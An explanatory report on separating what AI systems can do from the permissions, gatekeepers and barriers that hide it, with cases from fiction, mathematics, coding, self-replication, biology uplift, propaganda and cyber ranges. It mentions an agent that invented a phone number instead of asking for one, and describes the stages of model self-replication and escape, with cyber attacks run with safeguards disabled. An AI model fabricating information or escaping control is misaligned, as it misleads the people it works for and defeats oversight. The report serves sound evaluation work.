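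Someone usually has to judge the answer to a question about ability. The list for Open Philanthropy suggests a "resolution council" to settle questions that no public source can answer. It also asks when an AI will write a paper that "could be published" in a good humanities journal, as judged by experts. An editor's refusal to consider machine-written work would then not affect the answer. However, forecasters would have to predict the experts' standards as well as the AI's ability, and the experts may disagree as much as the two NeurIPS committees did.

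Some question writers try to describe ability through a hypothetical choice by a company. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. No one has to be fired for the milestone to be met, so labour law and loyalty to colleagues don't delay the date. But outsiders can't observe a hypothetical choice, and the company's executives have an interest in how the question is answered.

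Published test results can avoid both the gatekeeper and the need for a verdict. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert takes to do them. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected three. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview. Forecasters could see within three weeks that progress was faster than they had expected, whereas they might wait a decade to learn that a forecast about a Nobel Prize was wrong.

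No such published measure exists for songs, but forecasters could separately estimate the chance that a panel will rate an AI song as highly as current top-20 songs in a blind comparison and the chance that an AI song will reach the top 20. If they put the first at 90% and the second at 26%, most of their doubt would be about the charts and the public. A later ban would lower only the second forecast.

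## How can ability be measured apart from permission?

There are six ways to find out what an AI system can do when a gatekeeper or a market might hide its ability. One is a blind panel, which could test whether listeners rate an AI song as highly as a top-20 hit, but a forecaster can't learn the result until someone runs the panel. The others are to apply the gatekeeper's standard without its admission rule, check the work with a program, compare one system under different rules, record every attempt, and ask forecasters what would happen if the gatekeeper admitted AI work.

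### Blind comparison

A blind comparison keeps the judges' attitude to machines out of their verdict. The organisers collect work whose origin they know, put it all in the same format, shuffle it and ask people which they prefer. This takes minutes with songs but many hours with books, so most tests of AI prose have used short passages.

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 avid readers roughly the first 8,000 words of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in two English versions, one by a professional translator and one by AI agents. Each reader compared the versions for two books, finishing one version before starting the other. They preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons, a margin that chance could easily produce. At least a day later, they compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300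 words and chose the human version 522 times out of 772. The second result was clearer, but the test was less realistic because hardly anyone reads a novel that way.

Even with the source hidden, the readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. They identified the AI version in only 17 of the 30 comparisons, which is close to chance, so this bias probably helped both versions about equally and mainly made the difference in quality harder to see. Organisers should therefore ask judges to guess the source after giving their verdict, and report the results separately for right and wrong guesses.

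Blind tests also need participants' consent, which makes the concealment less complete. Organisers can hide which texts AI wrote, but they can't honestly let participants assume that people wrote everything. Participants who know that AI may have written a text will look for signs of it, unlike ordinary customers.

The choice of judges can reverse the result. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers preferred human prose to prose from prompted models, while general readers thought the AI prose was better written. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) puts the gap between expert and lay preferences at 38.7 percentage points before fine-tuning and 6.7 points after. A panel of experts may therefore be a poor guide to what the public will buy. General readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so a test that relies on them needs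 hundreds of people.

### The gatekeeper's standard without its rule

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that some open-source software projects forbid AI contributions altogether. A maintainer of such a project can still say whether a change would be good enough if a person had sent it. A panel of these maintainers would use the gatekeepers' expertise to judge the work without applying the rule about its origin.

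In 2025, former medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad tested the ability of an experimental OpenAI model by grading its proofs themselves, without relying on the Olympiad to do so. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the model solved five of the six problems under the contest's time limits. The medallists gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

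Dropping the rule doesn't remove the judges' prejudices. The study of open-source projects found that many of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI changes were subjective, such as that a change "simply looks AI to me". The panel should therefore also not know whether a person or an AI produced the work. METR used this kind of blinding when it asked maintainers to review code without telling them its source.

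The First Proof project closely imitated a mathematics journal's review process. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its second round, in which thirty experts refereed 39 AI submissions on ten problems whose solutions nobody had published. In this double-blind review, referees considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. Each submission had two or three referees, so the round needed roughly 80 to 120 reports, and the organisers would need more for every new system.

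Gatekeepers can avoid repeating this work by writing down their standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the FrontierCode coding benchmark. That is more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, but the benchmark can then be used to test any number of systems.

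A written standard can also change. Cognition made the tasks larger and the requirements stricter in version 2.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Anyone tracking progress therefore has to compare scores from the same version.

Panels of judges work badly when the gatekeeper has no standard of quality. A bestseller list counts sales, so judges deciding whether a novel is "good enough" for it have to guess what buyers want.

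### Automatic checks

If a program can check whether work is correct, the result doesn't have to depend on anyone's taste or rules. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician, built a benchmark from 68 unproved conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof-checking language. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none.

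Such scores can understate mathematical ability. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument needs.

Tests of ordinary software can be wrong in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct programs because they required details the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete programs passed.

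There is no reliable automatic check for fiction yet. When Ferstler and colleagues scored their translations with automatic measures, including AI judges, every measure gave higher scores to the machine versions that readers liked less.

### One system under different rules

An observer can separate ability from permission by comparing how the same system does in two places, or at two dates, that differ in little but their rules. Waymo's paid rides in San Francisco and the patent applications for DABUS showed how much a result can change when only the rules do.

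Someone could release the same AI song in Australia, where the chart excludes it, and in the United States, where the chart does not. If the song gets enough streams for the top 20 in both countries but charts only in the United States, the Australian rule explains the difference. If it gets few streams in either country, the comparison provides no information about the rule.

Comparing places with strict and lenient rules measures the effect of a rule better than it measures ability. The most lenient gatekeeper may test nothing, as with South Africa's patent office, so success there can't replace a test of ability. Developers also choose where to launch and probably favour places that suit their systems, so results from the lenient places overstate how well the systems would have done elsewhere.

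### Recording every attempt

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Terence Tao complained about reports of AI solving open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also found that the reports often omit the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution already existed in the literature.

*FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra, given more attempts and larger budgets outside the main test, eventually settled five conjectures. It disproved one of them in all six attempts, but proved another in only one of three. It also made 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures without settling any. All this cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. The headline "AI settles five Erdős problems" would be accurate, but readers would need the fuller record to judge how reliable or expensive the system was.

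A record should also show what happened to apparent successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open. The researchers counted 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. The AI seemed to have found new solutions to only five, or 0.7% of the 700.

Publishing has the same problem on a much larger scale. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that authors in the United States self-published more than 3.5 million books in 2025, and that one man had 445 titles for sale on Amazon. If one of his books became a bestseller, an assessment of his ability would also have to count the other 444.

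Evaluators can separate ability from permission in a single attempt by recording each stage of the work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an AI agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent about $975 more checking for a decision. Someone who saw only the $1,000 total would greatly overestimate the cost of making the app.

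Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A record of only "published" or "not published" would have left out these problems. But detailed records are hard to study, because the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Developers also have a reason to omit embarrassing parts.

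### Forecasts that assume permission

Forecasters can set permission aside by assuming that it will be granted. For example, they could answer the question, "If a major publisher brings out an openly AI-written novel by the end of 2028, will one reach the *New York Times* bestseller list by the end of 2029?" *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses pairs of questions like this, one conditional on an event happening and the other on it not happening.

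The answers have to fit together. Let $B$ be an AI-written bestseller by the end of 2029 and $O$ the publisher's acceptance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a forecaster gives $O$ a 10% chance, $B$ a 40% chance if $O$ happens, and $B$ a 2% chance otherwise, through self-publishing or concealment. Then

$$P(B) = P(O)\,P(B\mid O) + P(\text{not } O)\,P(B\mid \text{not } O) = 0.1\times 0.4 + 0.9\times 0.02 \approx 0.06.$$

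If the same person also gives an AI bestseller a 20% chance overall, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

A conditional question is void if its condition never holds. The forecaster here sees a 90% chance of that, so nobody has much reason to think hard about the 40% forecast. Publishers are also most likely to accept AI novels in a future where the novels have improved or readers have stopped objecting. The 40% applies to that future, so it isn't an estimate of what would happen if publishers changed their minds tomorrow.

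The forecast might affect the condition, since a publisher who saw the 40% might decide that an AI novel was worth the risk. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. *Evidence Markets* (2026) offers a possible remedy for void questions by proposing prediction markets that settle on evidence submitted by the traders. A market on AI fiction could then settle on a blind trial, without waiting for a publisher.

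### Replacing the bestseller milestone

Metaculus' *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022) asks forecasters for a single date. The estimate from 99 forecasters was October 2029. That date combines their views on AI's writing, publishers' policies, readers' attitudes and marketing.

An author's existing following matters too. The World Economic Forum's *This is how big data can predict the next best-seller* (2018) reports that 85% of bestselling novelists had put several books on the list. A new AI author would lack a following, however good its novel was.

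A novel's text still affects how well it sells. eflowers, in *You Can't Write a Bestseller. That's OK, Because AI Can't Either*, recounts that two researchers trained an algorithm on 20,000 novels and reported in 2016 that it could identify bestsellers with 80–90% accuracy. But if one manuscript in 200 is a future bestseller and the algorithm correctly classifies 85% of both bestsellers and other manuscripts, only about one in 36 of its picks will be a bestseller, so it can't replace a test with readers.

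Five measures could together replace the milestone:

1. **Expert ranking.** Twelve editors and booksellers rank ten unlabelled novels, one of them by AI. Since they would recognise recent bestsellers, the other nine are advance copies that they have not seen. Once it is known which of these reached the list, the organisers count how often the experts ranked the AI novel above them.
2. **Completion and purchase.** One group of 200 readers gets the whole AI novel on an e-reader that records how far they read. Another 200 get the opening chapters and can buy the rest with their own money. Two more groups do the same with one of the new bestsellers. Everyone receives a flat fee, because paying people to finish would spoil the measure.
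3. **Human editing.** The team logs every hour that people spend on the text.
4. **Discarded manuscripts.** The team counts every complete novel that the system wrote and nobody submitted.
5. **Publishers' policy.** Forecasters separately estimate the chance that a major publisher will bring out an openly AI-written novel by the end of 2028.

All the numbers below are invented. They show four AI novels beside a typical bestseller.

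| Measure | Typical bestseller | Novel A | Novel B | Novel C | Novel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons with bestsellers won in the expert ranking | 50% | 48% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Readers who finished it | 60% | 58% | 34% | 61% | 59% |
| Readers who bought the rest | 12% | 11% | 3% | 13% | 12% |
| Hours of human editing | 120 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 900 |
| Complete manuscripts discarded | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 400 |
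| Chance that a major publisher accepts an AI novel | – | 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Novel A is about as good as a bestseller and needed little help, so its main obstacle is the publishers. Novel B impressed the experts, but most readers gave up on it, so it would probably fail even if every publisher welcomed AI. Novel C didn't impress the experts, but most readers finished it. An expert panel alone would have wrongly ruled it out as a possible bestseller.

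Novel D did as well as Novel A with both experts and readers, but people had chosen it from 401 manuscripts and spent more than five months of full-time work editing it. Its result shows what the system can produce with a dedicated team. To measure the system alone, the organisers would have to test unedited manuscripts picked at random.

The original milestone could easily rank these systems in the wrong order. Novel D might become a bestseller while Novel A never finds a publisher, even though A is much stronger evidence of what AI can do by itself.

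The trial would be expensive and still imprecise. Reading a 90,000-word novel takes about six hours, so twelve experts reading ten novels each would need 720 hours in total. At $27.50 an hour, the rate Ferstler and colleagues paid ordinary readers, the experts' reading alone would cost nearly $20,000. With 200 readers in each group, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points for the difference in completion and six for the difference in purchases. The trial could distinguish Novel B from a bestseller but might miss a smaller weakness in Novel A.

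Buyers might also behave differently outside the trial, where they would see a cover, reviews and perhaps an AI label. Publishers' policy, which is forecast separately, depends partly on the law. As SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) explains, American copyright does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship. A publisher might refuse Novel A because it couldn't stop others from copying the book.

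### When help makes a system look better

Novel D shows how a system can get too much credit, whereas a closed gate can hide its ability. People can choose an easy task, supply the main idea, repair the result or pick the best of many attempts. Bloom has criticised the use of his website's list of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, partly because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. For the benchmark, he chose the open problems that seemed most difficult and interesting, and settled the list before the evaluation.

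Without records, it is hard to tell later who contributed what. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how some people mistakenly thought that an AI had relied on a human's observation for its proof, and so had not worked alone. The publisher Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel in March 2026 after readers accused its author of using AI. The author denied it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here*. A log of the edits could have shown who changed which passages.

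Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. Their app agent needed help five times. Four times the cause was Apple's rules or a software crash, and the other time the agent had lost track of login details it had already received. Only that lapse counts against the agent, though others might dispute the judgement that the crash was a software problem. People also spent eight hours preparing the accounts and equipment.

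For an AI novel, a useful report would include:

- who chose the premise and wrote the instructions, and how long that took
- each human change to the text, with the reason for it
- how many drafts the system wrote, and who chose among them
- the cost of the computing, including failed attempts
- the original draft and the system's logs

Budgeting errors can also inflate a system's score. Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra's real prices were about twice what they had assumed, so it had been able to spend well over the $300 limit. They recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405, from its score.

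Forbidding all help would be unfair to the AI system, since human novelists have editors. Researchers running the bestseller trial could give the system's original draft to one group of readers and the edited version to another. If 25% finished the first and 59% finished the second, the editing would account for the difference of 34 percentage points. The researchers could then give the same editors a weaker system's draft to see how much the original system had contributed.

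### When the sales record is the right measure

For some questions, the bestseller list is a better measure than a blind trial. A novelist who wants to know whether AI will reduce their income by 2030 needs a forecast of what people will buy, under whatever rules publishers adopt. If readers would enjoy AI novels but never buy them, the novelist has less to worry about than a blind trial would suggest.

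The same is true of a government planning support for writers, or a court assessing the harm AI has done to the market for an author's books. Permission, marketing and prejudice all affect sales, so a measure that excluded them would not show AI's actual effect on the market. Total sales of AI and human books would be a more useful measure than a single bestseller, because thousands of AI books that each sell a few copies could take more income from writers than one hit.

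## Can outside barriers hide a dangerous ability?

Outside barriers can hide a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause severe harm, such as hacking networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Underestimating one is more serious than underestimating an AI novelist because of a publisher's ban, a mistake that harms few people. If AI has not yet caused a particular harm, it may be unable to, or nobody may have tried, or a bank, supplier, online platform or security team may have stopped the attempt. The danger can grow without any change in the model if more people start trying or a bank relaxes its checks.

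### Self-replication

A model replicates itself if it gets a working copy running on computers outside its developer's control. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures the skills this requires with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), gaining access to computers, copying the model onto them and keeping that access. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

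The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. In these tests, they did better at the stages where a bank or cloud company could turn them away than at the technical work that follows. But the tests are simplified, and a real bank may be harder to satisfy than a simulated one.

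A score of 60% may sound as if self-replication would usually work, but a model would have to get through every stage in turn without anyone noticing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two stages, 40% at the third and 20% at the fourth. Its average score is 60%, but its chance of completing all four is

$$0.9\times 0.9\times 0.4\times 0.2 \approx 0.06.$$

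The institute thought models of that time unlikely to succeed in real conditions, though newer ones may do better.

Scoring each stage separately can reveal progress that a barrier would hide. If banks and cloud companies turned away every model, an observer who waited for a real escape would miss any improvement at the later stages. The institute also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted, so the absence of escaped copies is partly due to a lack of attempts.

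### Novices in a laboratory

The main concern with biological weapons is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

AI helps novices a lot with the written part of the work. The AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tests novices entirely on computers, with written questions for people from fields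 such as English and philosophy, and longer programming tasks for people with scientific backgrounds.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this help carries over to physical work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

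Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to succeed.

Results on the individual tasks were slightly different. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

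Refusals and suppliers can't easily explain why the uplift was so small, because the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off and the laboratory was fully stocked. The models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial is therefore much better evidence about ability than an absence of attacks would be. But it tested mid-2025 models on people with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, more practised users or automated laboratory equipment could increase the uplift.

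The laboratory supplied the materials, so the trial could not measure how much protection suppliers provide. A participant who completed every task would not have shown that they could do the same outside, where they would have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials. A company that sells genetic material can check the order and the customer before shipping. If these checks stop most people who would misuse the material, an absence of attacks is weak evidence of how much AI could help them.

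### Audiences for propaganda

Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. But experimenters recruit people to read the content, while propagandists have to find their own readers, and a persuasive article can't change minds if nobody sees it.

In August 2026 OpenAI described an unusually elaborate Russian campaign built around a website. The site contained copied and misattributed academic work, as well as an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

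Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October had more mixed results, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written social media comments drew little attention. Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

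Outlets passed the Iranian articles on to their own readers, an advantage the comments lacked. If editors had checked the seven journalists' identities, the campaign would have been smaller, though ChatGPT would have been just as capable. The comparison is rough because articles and comments are different kinds of writing, and people may have done much of the work on the articles.

Reach and persuasion also need separate measures, because influence depends on both. An official denial shows that a claim has spread, whether or not anyone believed it. Experiments can show that a text changes opinions, but participants might not have chosen to read it on their own. A campaign with a tiny audience is therefore weak evidence that AI is unpersuasive, and a text's success in an experiment is weak evidence that a campaign would work.

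The model's developer can also block a dangerous use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a "large-scale" and sustained effort. The refusal reflects OpenAI's restrictions and doesn't show whether ChatGPT could have written the plan. The people behind the operations evidently had other ways to run them.

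### Simulated networks and real attacks

The clearest recent measurements are of hacking ability. The AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for AI models to attack. The table compares two of them and gives the dates when the institute published its results.

| | The Last Ones (published April 2026) | Zero Energy (published December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small and weakly defended | hardened, following many recommended practices |
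| Deliberately planted way in | yes | no |
| Active defenders | none | none |
| Best result | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on the computers that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about what it could have done to the industrial part.

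Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested in November, typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three models attacked the same network with their developer's cyber safeguards disabled, so the difference reflects the models rather than the barriers.

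Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be surprising if the model's true success rate on this range were below about 78%. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In The Last Ones, the models also were not penalized for actions that would have triggered alerts. An intruder that sets off alarms can succeed in such a simulation but fail against a company whose staff notice and disconnect the machine.

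In September 2026, five months after the institute's April results, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

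Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some of that rise must have happened while officials were still saying they had not seen one on the expected scale. Anyone who concluded from the quiet early autumn that AI was little use to hackers would have had to change their mind by December.

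Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is at least seven times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count would also rise if more companies noticed breaches or reported them.

Even an accurate count of attacks would be a poor measure of what the best models can do. The NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access, so the count depends heavily on price and availability. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new types of attack, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

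That is reassuring about the attackers seen so far, but it may not apply to stronger systems. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and both Astra models still broke into it in every completed run. These runs don't show whether alert defenders would have stopped the models. In April the AI Security Institute said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. It could directly measure how much defenders reduce a model's success by running the same model on the same network with and without them.

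### The developer as gatekeeper

Companies that build models also control what the public sees of them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests related to advanced cybersecurity work, while a special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95%. A third version, without system-level cyber guardrails, responded to only 2%, which suggests that most of the refusals came from the model's own training rather than those outer guardrails. Responses aren't necessarily correct, so the 95% doesn't measure the model's skill.

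Refusals can even make the more capable of two models look less capable. When OpenAI also tested requests written to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone who compared how often the public versions helped with these requests would have found Astra about a fifth as helpful to a hacker as Sol. Yet with the safeguards off, Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol never solved it.

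Developers also know about new abilities before outsiders do. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out its highest cyber risk rating for the unreleased model Astra, and that it was testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that the company would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The AI Security Institute published its independent Zero Energy results on 1 December, almost four months after OpenAI's warning.

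Developers keep some findings secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a cut-down version of a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little immediate risk. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and did not name the algorithms. They had told the US government first, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

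Withholding the methods gives defenders time, but it also prevents researchers outside the companies from judging how difficult the discoveries were or how much people helped the AI. Without the statement, there would have been no public sign of the discoveries. Secrecy could also let a company exaggerate what its models can do, though in this case Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

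A developer can restrict access to a dangerous ability only until others have a similar model. Anyone can download open models and cheaply remove their safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites estimates that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that lag still holds, open models should match Mythos Preview's April abilities between August and December 2026. In a later analysis, the AI Security Institute found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025, but cautioned that this could not predict whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

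### Estimating ability and barriers separately

A good safety record does not necessarily mean that a system is weak, nor does a high test score necessarily mean that disaster is close. The invented figures below show how large both errors can be, assuming 1,000 attempted attacks a year in each row.

| | Success rate with no barriers | Share of attempts that barriers stop | Successful attacks a year | Successful attacks if the barriers fail |
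|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able system, strong barriers | 60% | 99% | 6 | 600 |
| Weak system, weaker barriers | 6% | 90% | 6 | 60 |

Counting only successful attacks would make the two situations look equally dangerous and would leave people unprepared for 600 attacks a year if the barriers failed. But an estimate based only on the 60% would be a hundred times too high while the barriers hold.

Both errors do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Too much caution can also hamper defenders. OpenAI had to set up a separate programme for security professionals because they need some of the help that its ordinary models refuse to give.

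The two estimates need separate tests because a more capable model is not necessarily better protected. The AI Security Institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to misuse and found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Its experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one model took them ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Safeguards that take seven hours to bypass can still deter many people, though they would not stop a determined expert.

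If a person needs only one supplier and can try several, the protection is roughly as good as the least careful supplier's checks. Protection is much stronger when an attacker has to get through every barrier. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts would together let through only one in a thousand. A barrier's durability matters as much as its present strength. Laboratory skill is a fairly durable barrier because it takes practice, and no company can remove that need by changing its policy.

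Neither estimate stays valid for long. A more capable model may get past checks that stopped the last one, so evaluators have to test the barriers again whenever the models improve, even if the banks, suppliers and defenders have changed nothing.

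## Do safety frameworks and AI laws set thresholds on ability or on its effects?

The leading AI developers have published frameworks that tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires more protection. Most of the developers' thresholds describe what a model could do, so a company can act before anyone uses the model to cause harm. Some depend on what the model has already changed. Thresholds in European Union and California laws also depend on the number of users or on revenue.

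### What the developers' thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The table paraphrases some of their thresholds.

| Developer and area | What the model has to do | What the threshold describes |
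|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | ability |
| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | ability |
| OpenAI, hacking ("Critical") | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal | ability |
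| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | help people with low or moderate resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | ability and expected effect |
| Anthropic, AI research | be able to replace all its research staff, or plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | ability or effect |
| OpenAI, AI research ("High") | help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | effect on the staff's work |
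| Google DeepMind, AI research | have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | effect |

Staff decide whether a model has reached any of these thresholds by judging whether test results and other evidence show the ability described, not by checking for a set score on a named test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, reasoning that they might miss new risks or set off a false alarm. Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that by August 2026, models were scoring so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research that the results could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

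Applying Anthropic's biological thresholds takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first but not the second. No trial had shown that a model could substitute for a world-leading weapons specialist, and nobody could run such a trial safely.

"Expected harm", the phrase Google DeepMind uses, depends not only on a model's ability but also on how many people would misuse it and how many of them a supplier or the police would stop. If governments began checking every order for genetic material, a model could drop below the threshold without losing any ability.

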